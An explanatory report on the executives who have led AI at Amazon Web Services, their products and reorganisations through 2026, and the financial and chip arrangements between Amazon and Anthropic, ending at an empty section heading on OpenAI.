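# The executives who lead AI at Amazon Web Services

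## Who has led AI at Amazon Web Services, and what did each of them run?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing division. It rents out computing power and storage from its data centres, so other organisations don't have to buy and maintain their own machines. Its customers include Netflix, Apple and Uber. Del Rey (2024), in *Matt Garman rose from intern to AWS CEO*, reported that AWS earned more than 60% of Amazon's $47 billion operating profit in the first nine months of 2024.

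Five executives have built AI at Amazon Web Services (AWS) or represented it publicly. Adam Selipsky was chief executive of AWS from 2021 until June 2024, and Matt Garman has held the job since then. Three vice presidents, Swami Sivasubramanian, Bratin Saha and Matt Wood, ran the AI products or explained them to customers. They and Garman were the public faces of AWS's work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), first under Selipsky and then after Garman took over. Saha and Wood had left by the end of 2024, but Wood returned in May 2026 to a newly created post.

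### What AWS sells, and why it matters who runs it

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can be adapted to many tasks. Examples include Claude, from the AI developer Anthropic, and Amazon's own Nova family. Most companies that want to use a foundation model have neither the chips to run it nor the staff to maintain them. With Amazon Bedrock, which AWS launched in April 2023, the customer's software sends a request to a model the customer has chosen, and AWS runs the model on its own machines and returns the response. An AWS spokesperson told Del Rey in late 2024 that tens of thousands of organisations, including the carmaker Ferrari, used Bedrock. Customers also set limits on what the models may answer. Garman told TIME that an insurance company, for example, would not want its application to give healthcare advice, though a healthcare company might.

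Amazon SageMaker is the older service and leaves more of the work to customers, who use it to build, train and run their own machine-learning models. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, used it for models that detect fraud and personalise its products. Sivasubramanian said on Amazon's website that Intuit's team had cut development time by up to 90%, but this is a best-case figure reported by the company that sells the service. More recently, AWS has added tools for building AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human prompting.

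Control of AWS matters for advanced AI because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips working together, and few developers own enough of them. In December 2024 Garman told TIME that AWS was using Trainium 2 chips to build Anthropic a cluster five times the size of its last one. Trainium is Amazon's alternative to Nvidia's chips for training and running AI models. Knight (2026), in *AI agents become the new developers AWS must win at re:Invent*, put Anthropic's spending on AWS at more than $110 billion. Whoever decides what AWS builds, for whom and at what price therefore has some say in how fast a leading developer can train its next model. The same people choose which models Bedrock offers and which safety controls come with them. But AWS has competitors, and in mid-2024 it held 31% of the world cloud market, against 25% for Microsoft and 11% for Google, according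 to CRN's *AWS’ AI And GenAI Leader Leaves For DigitalOcean As New CTO*.

### Selipsky and the 2024 succession

Selipsky came to the top job at AWS from sales and management. Andy Jassy, who ran AWS before becoming chief executive of Amazon, announced the choice in a 2021 email to staff. Jassy wrote that Selipsky had been one of the first vice presidents AWS hired, in 2005, and had run its sales, marketing and support for 11 years. Selipsky then led Tableau, a maker of data-analysis software, as it switched from selling licences to selling subscriptions and through its sale to Salesforce.

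Bedrock was the main AI product of his three years as chief executive. During that time AWS also released Amazon Q, an AI assistant for software developers and office workers. In April 2024 Jassy told investors that AI was already bringing in revenue at a rate of several billion dollars a year, and AWS's overall growth had risen to 17.2% from 13.2% a quarter earlier, CIO Dive reported.

But rivals had moved faster in public. When TIME told Garman that people thought Amazon had fallen behind, he did not dispute the perception. He said AWS had accepted it because business customers would eventually want a secure platform connected to their own data more than a quick chatbot. One AWS manager told Del Rey that Q's answers could be "comically incorrect at times", and another said it cited code libraries that did not exist. One employee added that Q seemed to have become more accurate and useful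 over the previous month or two, as AWS trained it using newer versions of Claude. AWS's spokesperson responded that Q ranked highly on leaderboards for coding assistants.

Jassy, Selipsky and Garman announced the handover in memos to staff in May 2024. Jassy wrote that he and Selipsky had agreed at the outset that Selipsky would probably stay for a few years and would spend part of that time preparing the next generation of leaders. Selipsky wrote that the business and the leadership team were in good shape, and that he wanted time with his family and time to think. GeekWire reported that the news surprised people outside the company. Neither Jassy nor Selipsky mentioned competition in AI. Accelerating growth makes their account plausible, but executives are unlikely to air a disagreement in a farewell memo, so the memos establish only their stated reasons.

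### Garman

Garman took over on 3 June 2024. He had joined AWS as an intern in the summer of 2005, while studying for an MBA, and returned full-time in 2006. Del Rey and TIME describe him as AWS's first product manager, but Jassy describes him as one of the first at AWS and the first for EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Garman also led the team that launched EBS, the storage that attaches to those servers, and in 2016 he became general manager of all AWS's computing services.

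Jassy's long account of Garman's career includes no AI product. Garman came closest to AI through hardware. In 2018, while he ran computing, AWS announced an EC2 server for demanding machine learning workloads. In 2020 Jassy moved him to sales, marketing and support. Del Rey wrote that many insiders expected him to get the top job in 2021. Selipsky got it instead, and Garman stayed in sales for another three years.

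Garman started cautiously as chief executive. He told Fortune reporter Jason Del Rey that he didn't want to "massively change anything", though in his first six months AWS closed at least 30 lesser-used services or stopped offering them to new customers. The current and former employees Del Rey interviewed disagreed over whether Garman's background suited a company that had to remake itself around AI. Del Rey also had reason to doubt that the AI strategy rested on Garman alone. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, presented the Nova models at AWS's conference in December 2024, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, said he spent about 95% of his remaining time at Amazon on AI. Nova came from Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) organisation, which Rohit Prasad led until the end of 2025.

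Garman told TIME that he was not the expert in any one thing, that his team members were usually better at their work than he would be, and that his job was to remove obstacles and connect the parts. He still held the job on 1 December 2026, when he opened re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. *Trust and security top of mind* (Kelly, 2026) reported that he used the speech to set out a strategy for agents.

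### Sivasubramanian, from databases to agents

Of the five, Sivasubramanian has the best-documented technical record, starting with his work on databases. He joined Amazon as an intern in 2005, while finishing a doctorate in computer science in Amsterdam. At the peak of the holiday shopping season, Amazon's website had a serious failure. The site relied on a commercial relational database, which keeps data in linked tables and guarantees that related changes succeed or fail together. To keep that guarantee, the database locks records while it changes them, and under heavy traffic transactions became deadlocked, each waiting for another to finish. In Amazon Science's *Amazon’s DynamoDB* (2022), Sivasubramanian says he asked why Amazon was using a relational database for work that didn't need its complexity or guarantees.

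Amazon's engineers built Dynamo instead. It stores each item under a key and spreads the items across many machines, so that it keeps working when some fail. DeCandia, Hastorun and colleagues (2007) explained in *Dynamo* that at Amazon's scale some machines were always failing. Sivasubramanian is seventh of the paper's nine authors, but the names are listed almost alphabetically, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed.

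Amazon's own engineers had to operate Dynamo. Customers wanted the same thing without having to run it themselves, and one of them, Don MacAskill of the photo site SmugMug, asked AWS's senior executives at a meeting why he could not have it as a service. AWS responded with DynamoDB, launched in January 2012, which lets a customer create a table while AWS handles the machines underneath. One early user ran a Super Bowl advertisement on it, scaling up to 100,000 writes a second and back down after the game. Sivasubramanian has said that AWS made him responsible for building DynamoDB, while Amazon Science more loosely calls him a "key contributor". He also co-wrote a 2022 paper on DynamoDB that again lists its 15 authors alphabetically, a practice that Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, described as common at the company.

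By his own account to Amazon's website, he taught himself the basics of deep learning during a trip to India, then wrote a memo setting out the services AWS would need if its customers were to use machine learning. AWS's leaders read it and asked him to run the business. He said that he was no expert in machine learning and still felt like a novice, but he had experience turning difficult internal technology into something customers could rent. SageMaker and Bedrock both follow that pattern.

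By January 2022, Sivasubramanian's role had grown to vice president for databases, analytics and machine learning. In September 2023 he joined the S-team, the group of senior leaders around Amazon's chief executive. SiliconANGLE's *Inside the AI revolution* (2024) described him as the key executive behind AWS's AI push. He was by then vice president of AI and data. He has been vice president of agentic AI since AWS formed an agentic AI group in March 2025. Amazon's *Swami Sivasubramanian, Vice President of Agentic AI, AWS* lists what his team has launched there, including the coding tool Kiro and AgentCore, a part of Bedrock for building and running agents. From May 2022 to May 2025 he also sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the US president. Moore's *In an era of times of great change* (2026) reported that he was on stage at re:Invent in December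 2026, still a vice president.

### Saha and Wood

Saha spent 14 years at Intel, then was a vice president for software infrastructure at Nvidia before joining AWS in 2018. When he left AWS, he was vice president and general manager for AI, machine learning and data infrastructure. The Conference Board's *Bratin Saha, Ph.D*, a speaker's biography from his time at AWS, says he led all of its machine-learning and AI services. New Equipment Digest's *Swami Sivasubramanian* says Sivasubramanian led all of them too. Most likely, Saha ran the AI services day to day inside Sivasubramanian's larger organisation, but neither biography states who reported to whom.

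In June 2024, two weeks after Garman took over, Saha became chief product and technology officer of DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company that serves start-ups and independent developers. DigitalOcean (2024) credited him with having "led the creation of" one of the fastest-growing businesses in AWS's history, while the Conference Board says only that he "helped build" it. As his new employer, DigitalOcean had an obvious reason to prefer the stronger wording, which CRN repeated almost unchanged.

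He stayed at DigitalOcean for 17 months. According to DigitalOcean's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025), a filing with the US financial regulator, he gave notice on 20 November 2025 "to pursue other opportunities" and left six days later, with no disagreement over how the company was run. The filing named no next employer. StorageNewsletter's *DigitalOcean Appoints Vinay Kumar as Chief Product and Technology Officer* (2026) reported in January that his successor was Kumar, a founding member of Oracle's cloud business.

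Matt Wood became AWS's vice president of AI in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, after more than a decade at the company. Milken Institute's *Matt Wood* describes the job as working with customers, partners and AWS's own teams to get AI into use across industries. He helped launch SageMaker and several data services, and his last project was the rollout of Amazon Q. CRN's *The 5 Biggest AWS Executive Departures Of 2024* (2024) describes him as a frequent keynote speaker. He left in the autumn of 2024, and on 29 October PwC (2024), the accounting and consulting firm, announced him as its US and global commercial technology and innovation officer.

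Matt Wood returned to AWS as chief AI and technology officer after 19 months at PwC. Cohesity's *Dr. Matt Wood* dates his return to May 2026. He reports to Julia White, the chief marketing officer, according to an internal memo that GeekWire saw, although his title suggests that he runs AWS's AI and trade headlines now call him its "AI chief". White wrote that he would work with customers and product teams, relay customers' needs to those teams, and represent AWS at industry events.

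His public appearances since then match that description. In October, *AWS AI Chief On Making AI ‘Cheap And Easy’* (Haranas, 2026) quoted him on AWS's aim of making a valuable AI system as easy to build as a website. In his closing keynote at re:Invent on 3 December, he urged developers to "embrace the prototype" and resist pressure from boards to rush into production, according to *AI is expanding ambition, says AWS tech chief* (Mzekandaba, 2026). That was odd advice from someone in his job, because White had hired him partly to help customers get from experiments to production, which Garman had named as AWS's goal for 2025.

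### Who gets the credit for Bedrock

Posts and dates are fairly easy to establish, but it is much harder to tell who was responsible for which product, because the biographies overlap. Amazon calls Sivasubramanian the "driving force" behind both SageMaker and Bedrock. CRN says Saha helped build AWS's generative AI business through products including SageMaker, Bedrock and Q. Cohesity says Wood helped to "build, launch, or scale" SageMaker and Bedrock, without specifying which of those he did. Jassy's farewell memo places the release of Bedrock and Q under Selipsky's direction. AWS's *Swami Sivasubramanian* makes the broadest claim, including DynamoDB, a database, among the "AI services" he led.

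These statements could all be true, since many people help create a large service, but they are weak evidence of how much any one person contributed. Dynamo has a research paper with nine named authors, but the claims about Bedrock come from employers' biographies, a farewell memo and trade reporting that relied on a press release. The record does show who held which post when Bedrock launched in April 2023: Selipsky was chief executive, Sivasubramanian led the AI and machine-learning portfolio, Saha was general manager for AI services, Wood was the vice president who took those services to customers, and Garman was head of sales.

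## How has Amazon reorganised its AI work around agents?

At the start of 2025 Sivasubramanian still ran AWS's databases, analytics and AI services, including Bedrock and SageMaker. By the end of 2026 Amazon had split up that portfolio. Sivasubramanian led a new group for agents, Bedrock and SageMaker had moved to the part of AWS that runs its servers, and Amazon's own models and chips were in an organisation outside Garman's control. Amazon had also reportedly stopped developing most of its Nova models in favour of Ergo, a new model designed for agents.

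### The agent group of March 2025

Garman announced the new group in an email to staff on 4 March 2025. He wrote that agentic AI could be "the next multi-billion business for AWS" and that agents were core to the next wave of innovation. Bensinger reported in *Amazon’s AWS forms new group focused on agentic AI* that Sivasubramanian would lead the group and report directly to Garman. NBC Washington's *Amazon's cloud unit forms agentic AI group* noted that, among Amazon's rivals, Microsoft had announced an agent service in November 2024, Google had promised selected customers its Agentspace tool in December, and OpenAI had opened its Operator agent to paying users in January.

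Sivasubramanian told colleagues that his group would take in several existing teams and include the vice presidents Asa Kalavade, Dilip Kumar and Deepak Singh. The teams probably included people who had worked on the Amazon Q assistant, because the group's later products have similar uses: Kiro for writing code, Quick for office work and Transform for updating old software.

Bedrock and SageMaker did not go with him. On the same day, Peter DeSantis, then a senior vice president at AWS, moved both services into the compute organisation, which rents out AWS's servers. He gave staff a general reason, that his changes would help "accelerate innovation". A more specific reason is that Bedrock's customers pay AWS to run models on its chips, so the service depends heavily on the people who manage those chips.

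Sivasubramanian therefore lost the two services for which Amazon gives him the most credit. In return, he got the business that Garman expected to grow next and began reporting directly to Garman. Business Insider's *A leaked AWS org chart shows who reports to CEO Matt Garman* lists him among the executives who became direct reports after January 2025. His work was never clearly separate from the compute organisation's, though, because his team's AgentCore is part of Bedrock.

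AWS then hired managers for the new products. CRN's *AWS Hires Two Vice Presidents To Drive Agentic AI* reported that David Richardson had returned to AWS to run AgentCore and that a second new vice president would work on Kiro. The Information reported that Garman had overhauled AI product leadership more widely, including by hiring an executive from Microsoft to run AWS's products for searching company data and building agents. By June 2026, according to GeekWire, Sivasubramanian's division had become a test case for running Amazon like a start-up, with small teams shipping in months what had once taken a year.

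### Models and chips go to DeSantis

On 17 December 2025 Andy Jassy told employees that DeSantis would lead a new organisation covering Nova and the AGI organisation behind it, Amazon's chips (including Trainium) and its work on quantum computing. DeSantis would report directly to Jassy. Rohit Prasad, who had led the AGI organisation, had decided to leave at the end of the year. Pieter Abbeel, a co-founder of the robotics start-up Covariant, would lead the team that builds Amazon's base models while continuing to work with its robotics team.

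In the memo, which Amazon published, Jassy gave two reasons. Amazon often starts a business wherever a customer first needs it and later reconsiders where it belongs. He also saw advantages in "optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure". Engineers who design a model and a chip together can fit each to the other, which can make the model faster or cheaper to run. DeSantis suited that aim because he had led the 2015 acquisition of Amazon's chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and later ran AWS's data centres.

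Jassy praised Prasad and gave no sign of dissatisfaction, crediting his organisation with twelve foundation models that tens of thousands of companies were using. Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) described the AGI organisation as part of a scramble, after ChatGPT appeared, to develop a competitive language model that could revive Alexa, with former Alexa executives in nearly all the leading posts. Prasad gave no hint that he was about to leave when GeekWire interviewed him at re:Invent that month. GeekWire also noted that people still generally saw Amazon as a follower in generative AI. Jassy may have wanted a different kind of leader, but nothing he wrote confirms it.

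Garman followed with his own memo, dividing AWS into seven groups. Three dealt directly with AI. Dave Brown ran compute, platform and AI services, Sivasubramanian ran agentic AI, and Colleen Aubrey ran "applied AI solutions". The other four covered storage and analytics, databases, security, and data centres. DeSantis had previously overseen compute, storage, databases and some of the AI services, so his move removed a layer of management. The leaked chart shows Brown and the heads of storage, databases and security all reporting to Garman. Business Insider counted 15 direct reports to Garman, while Perloff, in *Amazon Web Services*, counted 12 on 29 January 2026.

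After December 2025, DeSantis was responsible for building Amazon's models and Garman for selling models and agents to customers. No one below Jassy has authority over both men. Their incentives differ because Bedrock also offers models from Anthropic, Meta and others, so Garman can do well even if nobody wants Amazon's own. DeSantis needs AWS to sell his models to business customers, and they compete there with every other developer's models.

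The division had one large exception at first, because the AGI organisation also did agent research in its AGI Lab. Amazon had set up the lab in 2024 after hiring most of the team at the start-up Adept. David Luan ran the lab and Amazon's research and development on agents.

### Departures and cuts in 2026

Luan left in the first half of 2026 or shortly before. In July, Amazon changed both sides of the arrangement within about two weeks.

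Brown left AWS at the end of the month after nearly 19 years. He had started as a developer on EC2 in Cape Town and finished as senior vice president for compute and machine-learning services. Garman told staff only that Brown had taken a role outside the company. Dave Treadwell, who had run the technology behind Amazon's online shops for most of a decade, replaced him on 1 August. Garman cited that background when he explained the choice to employees, saying that Treadwell had been one of AWS's largest and "most vocal" customers and knew how to run technology at the same scale. The organisation Treadwell took over had received Bedrock and SageMaker in 2025.

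Amazon confirmed on 22 July that it was "eliminating some roles" in its AGI organisation, but did not disclose how many. A spokesperson quoted in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) said that large models remained among the most important things the company was working on, and that it was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers". Amazon closed the AGI Lab and confirmed the closure of its AGI site in San Francisco.

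A week later Business Insider reported, from unnamed insiders, that Amazon was winding down most of Nova. PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* (2026) relayed that the affected models included the two high-end ones, Premier and Omni, as well as the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas. Some employees said these were now in "keep the lights on" mode, meaning Amazon maintains them for existing customers but gives their development low priority. Engineers and computing power were moving to Abbeel's team, now called Frontier Model Research. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* added that a new flagship was expected at re:Invent and might still carry the Nova name.

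Amazon replied that it was "continuing to invest in and support the Nova models our customers rely on today", and investing in the next generation of frontier research. The reply and the report could both be true, because a company can support a model for years without improving it. Amazon may also have been thinking of products that Business Insider did not list, such as the smaller Nova 2 Lite or Nova Forge, a service that lets customers build their own models from Nova. Jassy had cited the launch of Nova 2 as a sign of momentum only seven months earlier, so if the insiders were right, Amazon changed its plans quickly.

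In the same week, Sivasubramanian announced that his group would become "Agentic AI & Emerging Technologies". He kept Kiro, Quick and Transform, and gained work on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with formal logic, and AWS Context, a service that maps how a company's data fits together so that agents can query it. GeekWire reported that his promotion was separate from the AGI cuts and that the two organisations operated independently. Even so, Amazon expanded its agent group in the same month that it cut its model group.

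### What AWS launched in December 2026

Garman opened re:Invent on 1 December by calling the agent "an important new customer". In an earlier interview with Furrier (2026), *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, he went further and called agents "the super users of the cloud today".

The claim is wrong if taken literally, because the organisation that deploys an agent pays the bill, but the engineering point behind it is more serious. A human analyst runs a query, reads the result and decides what to ask next. An agent given the same problem can split it into hundreds or thousands of queries, run them at once, check the results for gaps and start again, so it needs servers that start in milliseconds and databases that can handle sudden bursts of work. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, accepted that agents could generate far more requests than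 the people they work for, but cautioned against claims that they already dominate the internet, since crawlers and other simple bots also count as automated traffic.

The most prominent launch from DeSantis's organisation was Ergo, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, and Amazon built it for coding and for long tasks that an agent carries out alone. In *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, Mzekandaba (2026) reports that AWS said customers had been asking for an open-weight model from a US provider. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these customers had no equally strong US alternative.

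Ergo's results are uneven. On DeepSWE, a public test of coding agents, it scored 74.2%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (71.2%) but behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro (77.9%). It does worse on longer tasks. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5% (Amazon, 2026), the best of any open-weight model in the comparison, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. Customers who want an agent to work unattended on the longest jobs have good reason to choose a rival's model. Ergo's main attractions are price and speed. On Amazon's internal software-engineering test, it averaged $1.41 and 14 minutes a task, costing about 10% less than Kimi and taking a third less time.

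The new chip system, Trainium3SR, is an early example of the joint design that Jassy had wanted. When a model answers a request, it first reads the whole prompt, then writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These two stages put different demands on hardware. Haranas (2026) explained in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* that the system uses Trainium3 for reading and a second chip, built around very fast memory, for writing. AWS said it had designed Ergo together with this hardware.

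AWS, Garman's side of the company, presented most of the rest, including Context, which gives agents a company's own definitions and data; Bedrock Gateway, which controls what they spend; and Greenlight, which enforces rules on what they may do. Albertson (2026) reported in *Agents at the center* that Garman told the audience customers would give agents only small jobs until they could rely on how agents behave. Sivasubramanian also spoke on stage, and Moore quoted him criticising people who meet great change by doing "the same thing they did yesterday".

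Hinchcliffe saw the whole programme as an attempt to turn a weakness in models into a strength in everything else that businesses need to use them. That fits the way Amazon has divided the work since 2025, and it would give AWS something to sell no matter which developer has the best model. But he pointed out that only some of the announced products were available immediately, while others were invitation-only previews or promised for 2027.

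### Who reports to whom in December 2026

- Matt Garman runs AWS and reports to Andy Jassy.
- Peter DeSantis runs Amazon's own models, chips and quantum computing, and also reports to Jassy. Mzekandaba calls his AGI unit part of AWS, but Jassy set it up outside Garman's line.
- Pieter Abbeel leads Frontier Model Research within DeSantis's organisation. Unconfirmed: whether he reports to DeSantis personally.
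- Swami Sivasubramanian leads Agentic AI & Emerging Technologies and reported to Garman on the leaked chart. Unconfirmed: whether that line survived the July expansion, and whether he still has AgentCore.
- Dave Treadwell leads compute and machine-learning services. Unconfirmed: that he reports to Garman, as Brown did, and that Bedrock and SageMaker are still in his organisation.
- Colleen Aubrey leads applied AI solutions, according to Garman's memo of December 2025. Unconfirmed: any change since.
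- Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer, reports to Julia White, the chief marketing officer.

### Has the bet on agents paid off?

AWS has grown quickly since Garman's email. It took in nearly $29 billion in the last quarter of 2024, or about $116 billion a year at that rate. CRN called it a $124 billion business in 2025, and Haranas called it a $184 billion one in December 2026. AWS does not appear to publish a separate figure for agents, and many other things could explain the growth, including AI developers renting chips to train their models. Garman said at re:Invent that inference, which means running models after they are trained, was growing fastest. Agents use a lot of inference, but so do ordinary chatbots.

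The evidence AWS offers is about time saved. Sivasubramanian said in 2025 that Amazon had saved 4,500 developer-years by using Q to upgrade its Java applications. Amazon reported that Air Canada had used Transform to modernise thousands of small programs in days, with 80% less time and cost than doing it by hand. AWS's *Agentic AI that moves as fast as you do* describes how six engineers took 76 days to finish a project planned for 30 developers. Amazon sells agents and chose these examples, and each depends on an estimate of what the work would have taken without agents. The examples make it plausible that customers will pay for agents, but they don't show how many do.

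AWS's revenue may never show whether agents have become a "multi-billion business". At $2 billion a year, such a business would make up about 1% of AWS's sales, too little to notice in the total. Much of the money would also be recorded under other services. When an agent built with Kiro runs a thousand queries, for example, the customer pays for them as database use.

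## What do Amazon and Anthropic gain from each other, and where does OpenAI fit?

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036. Amazon gets a very large cloud customer, a popular model to sell through Bedrock, and shares now worth many times what it paid. Anthropic gets capital, chips and access to AWS's customers. In February 2026 Amazon made a similar deal with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and promised it even more money.

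### How the arrangement works

Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023. In late 2024 it pledged another $4 billion, bringing its total to $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed to train and run its models on Amazon's chips. *AI Power Couple Recommits*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Amazon was still a minority investor with no seat on Anthropic's board. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon paid the $8 billion in stages between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025 for convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares.

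The two companies announced a larger deal in April 2026. Amazon invested $5 billion at once and offered up to $20 billion more, depending on commercial milestones, and Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years. Amazon put in another $5 billion during Anthropic's next funding round, so by 30 June it had invested $18 billion, and $15 billion of its offer remained. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity.

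Anthropic disclosed the exact spending commitment in the autumn, when it filed to go public. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported that Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, or pay AWS the difference. Anthropic can end the contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The "$110 billion-plus" that Knight reported in December 2026 matches this ten-year minimum, so it is mostly money that Anthropic has yet to pay.

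| | Announced in April 2026 | Disclosed in later filings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's spending on AWS | More than $100 billion over ten years | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Amazon's investment so far | $8 billion earlier, plus $5 billion | $18 billion by 30 June 2026 |
| Further money on offer | Up to $20 billion | $15 billion |
| Amazon's stake | Not given | 14.6% after the November listing, without votes |

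AWS also sells Claude to its customers, and more than 100,000 of them were using it on Bedrock by April 2026. AWS bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025, then fell to 44% in the first nine months of 2026.

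### How an investment comes back as revenue

Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic's minimum commitment to AWS averages $11 billion a year over ten years. At that rate, Anthropic would pay AWS $5 billion in less than six months. AWS counts those payments as revenue, but Amazon doesn't count its investment as an expense, because it exchanged cash for shares of the same value. AWS does have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity to earn the revenue, and it hasn't published its profit on Anthropic's business.

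The Decoder objected that such deals are circular because a cloud company gives money to an AI developer, which spends it with the same cloud company. The objection was strong in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue and investors had to cover the gap. It is weaker now because Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Even if Amazon invests the remaining $15 billion, its total investment of $33 billion would cover only 30% of what Anthropic must pay AWS. Most of the rest has to come from people who use Claude or from other investors.

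Anthropic's minimum of $11 billion a year is also a modest part of AWS's business, about 6% of the $184 billion yearly rate that Amazon (2026) reported for AWS in the third quarter. Anthropic may be spending well above the minimum, though, so its share could be higher.

### How Anthropic's rising value reaches Amazon's accounts

Amazon can also report a gain when Anthropic becomes more valuable, even if Amazon receives no cash. It holds two kinds of investment in Anthropic and accounts for them differently.

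The first is preferred stock, which Amazon revalues when other investors pay a new price. Fortune (2026) reported that this stock was worth $32 billion in Amazon's April filing, based on a funding round that had valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Amazon bought $5 billion more at that valuation, bringing the total to $37 billion. The next round raised $65 billion and valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Excluding the new money, Anthropic was worth $900 billion, 2.37 times its previous valuation. Multiplying $37 billion by 2.37 gives about $87.6 billion, and Amazon's $5 billion investment in the new round brings it to $92.6 billion. Amazon valued the stock at $92.5 billion in its June accounts, according to INDmoney.

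Only $10 billion of that increase was new cash. The other $50 billion or so was a paper gain. Amazon records such gains as non-operating income, so they raise its net profit but not the profit it reports for AWS.

The second kind is the convertible notes, which Amazon revalues every quarter. Their estimated value rose from $97.9 billion in June to $146.2 billion in September, but Amazon records gains on the notes under "other comprehensive income", outside net profit. The preferred stock hardly changed in value because no new funding round took place that quarter. Amazon's stake therefore grew by $48 billion while its net profit fell slightly from a year earlier. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in the same quarter of 2025 that Amazon did not repeat.

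These values depend heavily on judgment. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic had valued the same notes on the same day at $130.5 billion, $15.7 billion less than Amazon had. Anthropic's listing on 19 November gave both companies a public price to work from. At the offer price of $83, Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion, and the shares it could still get from its notes were worth about $128 billion more, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon would have to sell to turn any of this into cash, and selling so many shares could lower the price.

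### Project Rainier and Trainium

Project Rainier, which Garman described to TIME in December 2024, is the computing cluster that AWS built for Anthropic. It has nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. Amazon says it was the largest AI cluster in the world when it launched, and that Anthropic uses it to train Claude and run the model for customers. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips in total, including those outside Rainier.

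Under the 2026 deal, Anthropic can secure up to five gigawatts of capacity. It expected nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of the year, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Its ten-year spending commitment also covers Trainium4, which nobody has used at scale. Garman said at re:Invent that the first Trainium4 servers should enter production in the second half of 2027 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

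Anthropic gets some influence over those chips in return. Its engineers talk to Amazon's chip designers at Annapurna Labs almost daily, and Amazon uses what they learn from training Claude to design the next generation. This may be worth as much to Amazon as the rent Anthropic pays, because a chip that has trained one of the world's best models is much easier to sell to other customers. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027.

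Neither company relies on Trainium alone. AWS plans to install two million more Nvidia chips over two years. Anthropic also uses chips from Google, Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to different chips.

### What AWS's leaders did

Jassy has been the main public voice on the investments, but all three AWS leaders had a part. Selipsky was running AWS when the alliance began in September 2023. Two months later he brought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on stage at re:Invent and told customers to avoid a cloud provider that depended mainly on one model developer. He was plainly referring to Microsoft, which relied on OpenAI, whose board had just fired and rehired its chief executive. Sivasubramanian spoke for AWS in March 2024, when Amazon finished investing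 its first $4 billion, and presented the alliance as a way to give customers better AI. Garman led AWS during the second $4 billion investment and the 2026 deal, and has put more emphasis on the joint work on chips.

### Regulators and the Pentagon

In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not investigate the partnership under merger law, because Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million threshold and the two companies' combined market share was too small. The decision was about the regulator's powers and didn't establish that the partnership was good for competition. It was also based on sales from when Anthropic was far smaller.

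In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then chaired by Lina Khan, opened an inquiry into AI partnerships in January 2024. A year later, its staff reported that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about those developers. The staff did not accuse Amazon or Anthropic of breaking the law. Both reviews came before the 2026 deals. In November 2026, Khan told Axios that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reported.

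Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also put some of AWS's Claude sales at risk, though how many is unclear. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of military work, and many defence contractors use AWS. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) records that a federal court in California ruled the designation unlawful retaliation on 27 August.

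### OpenAI

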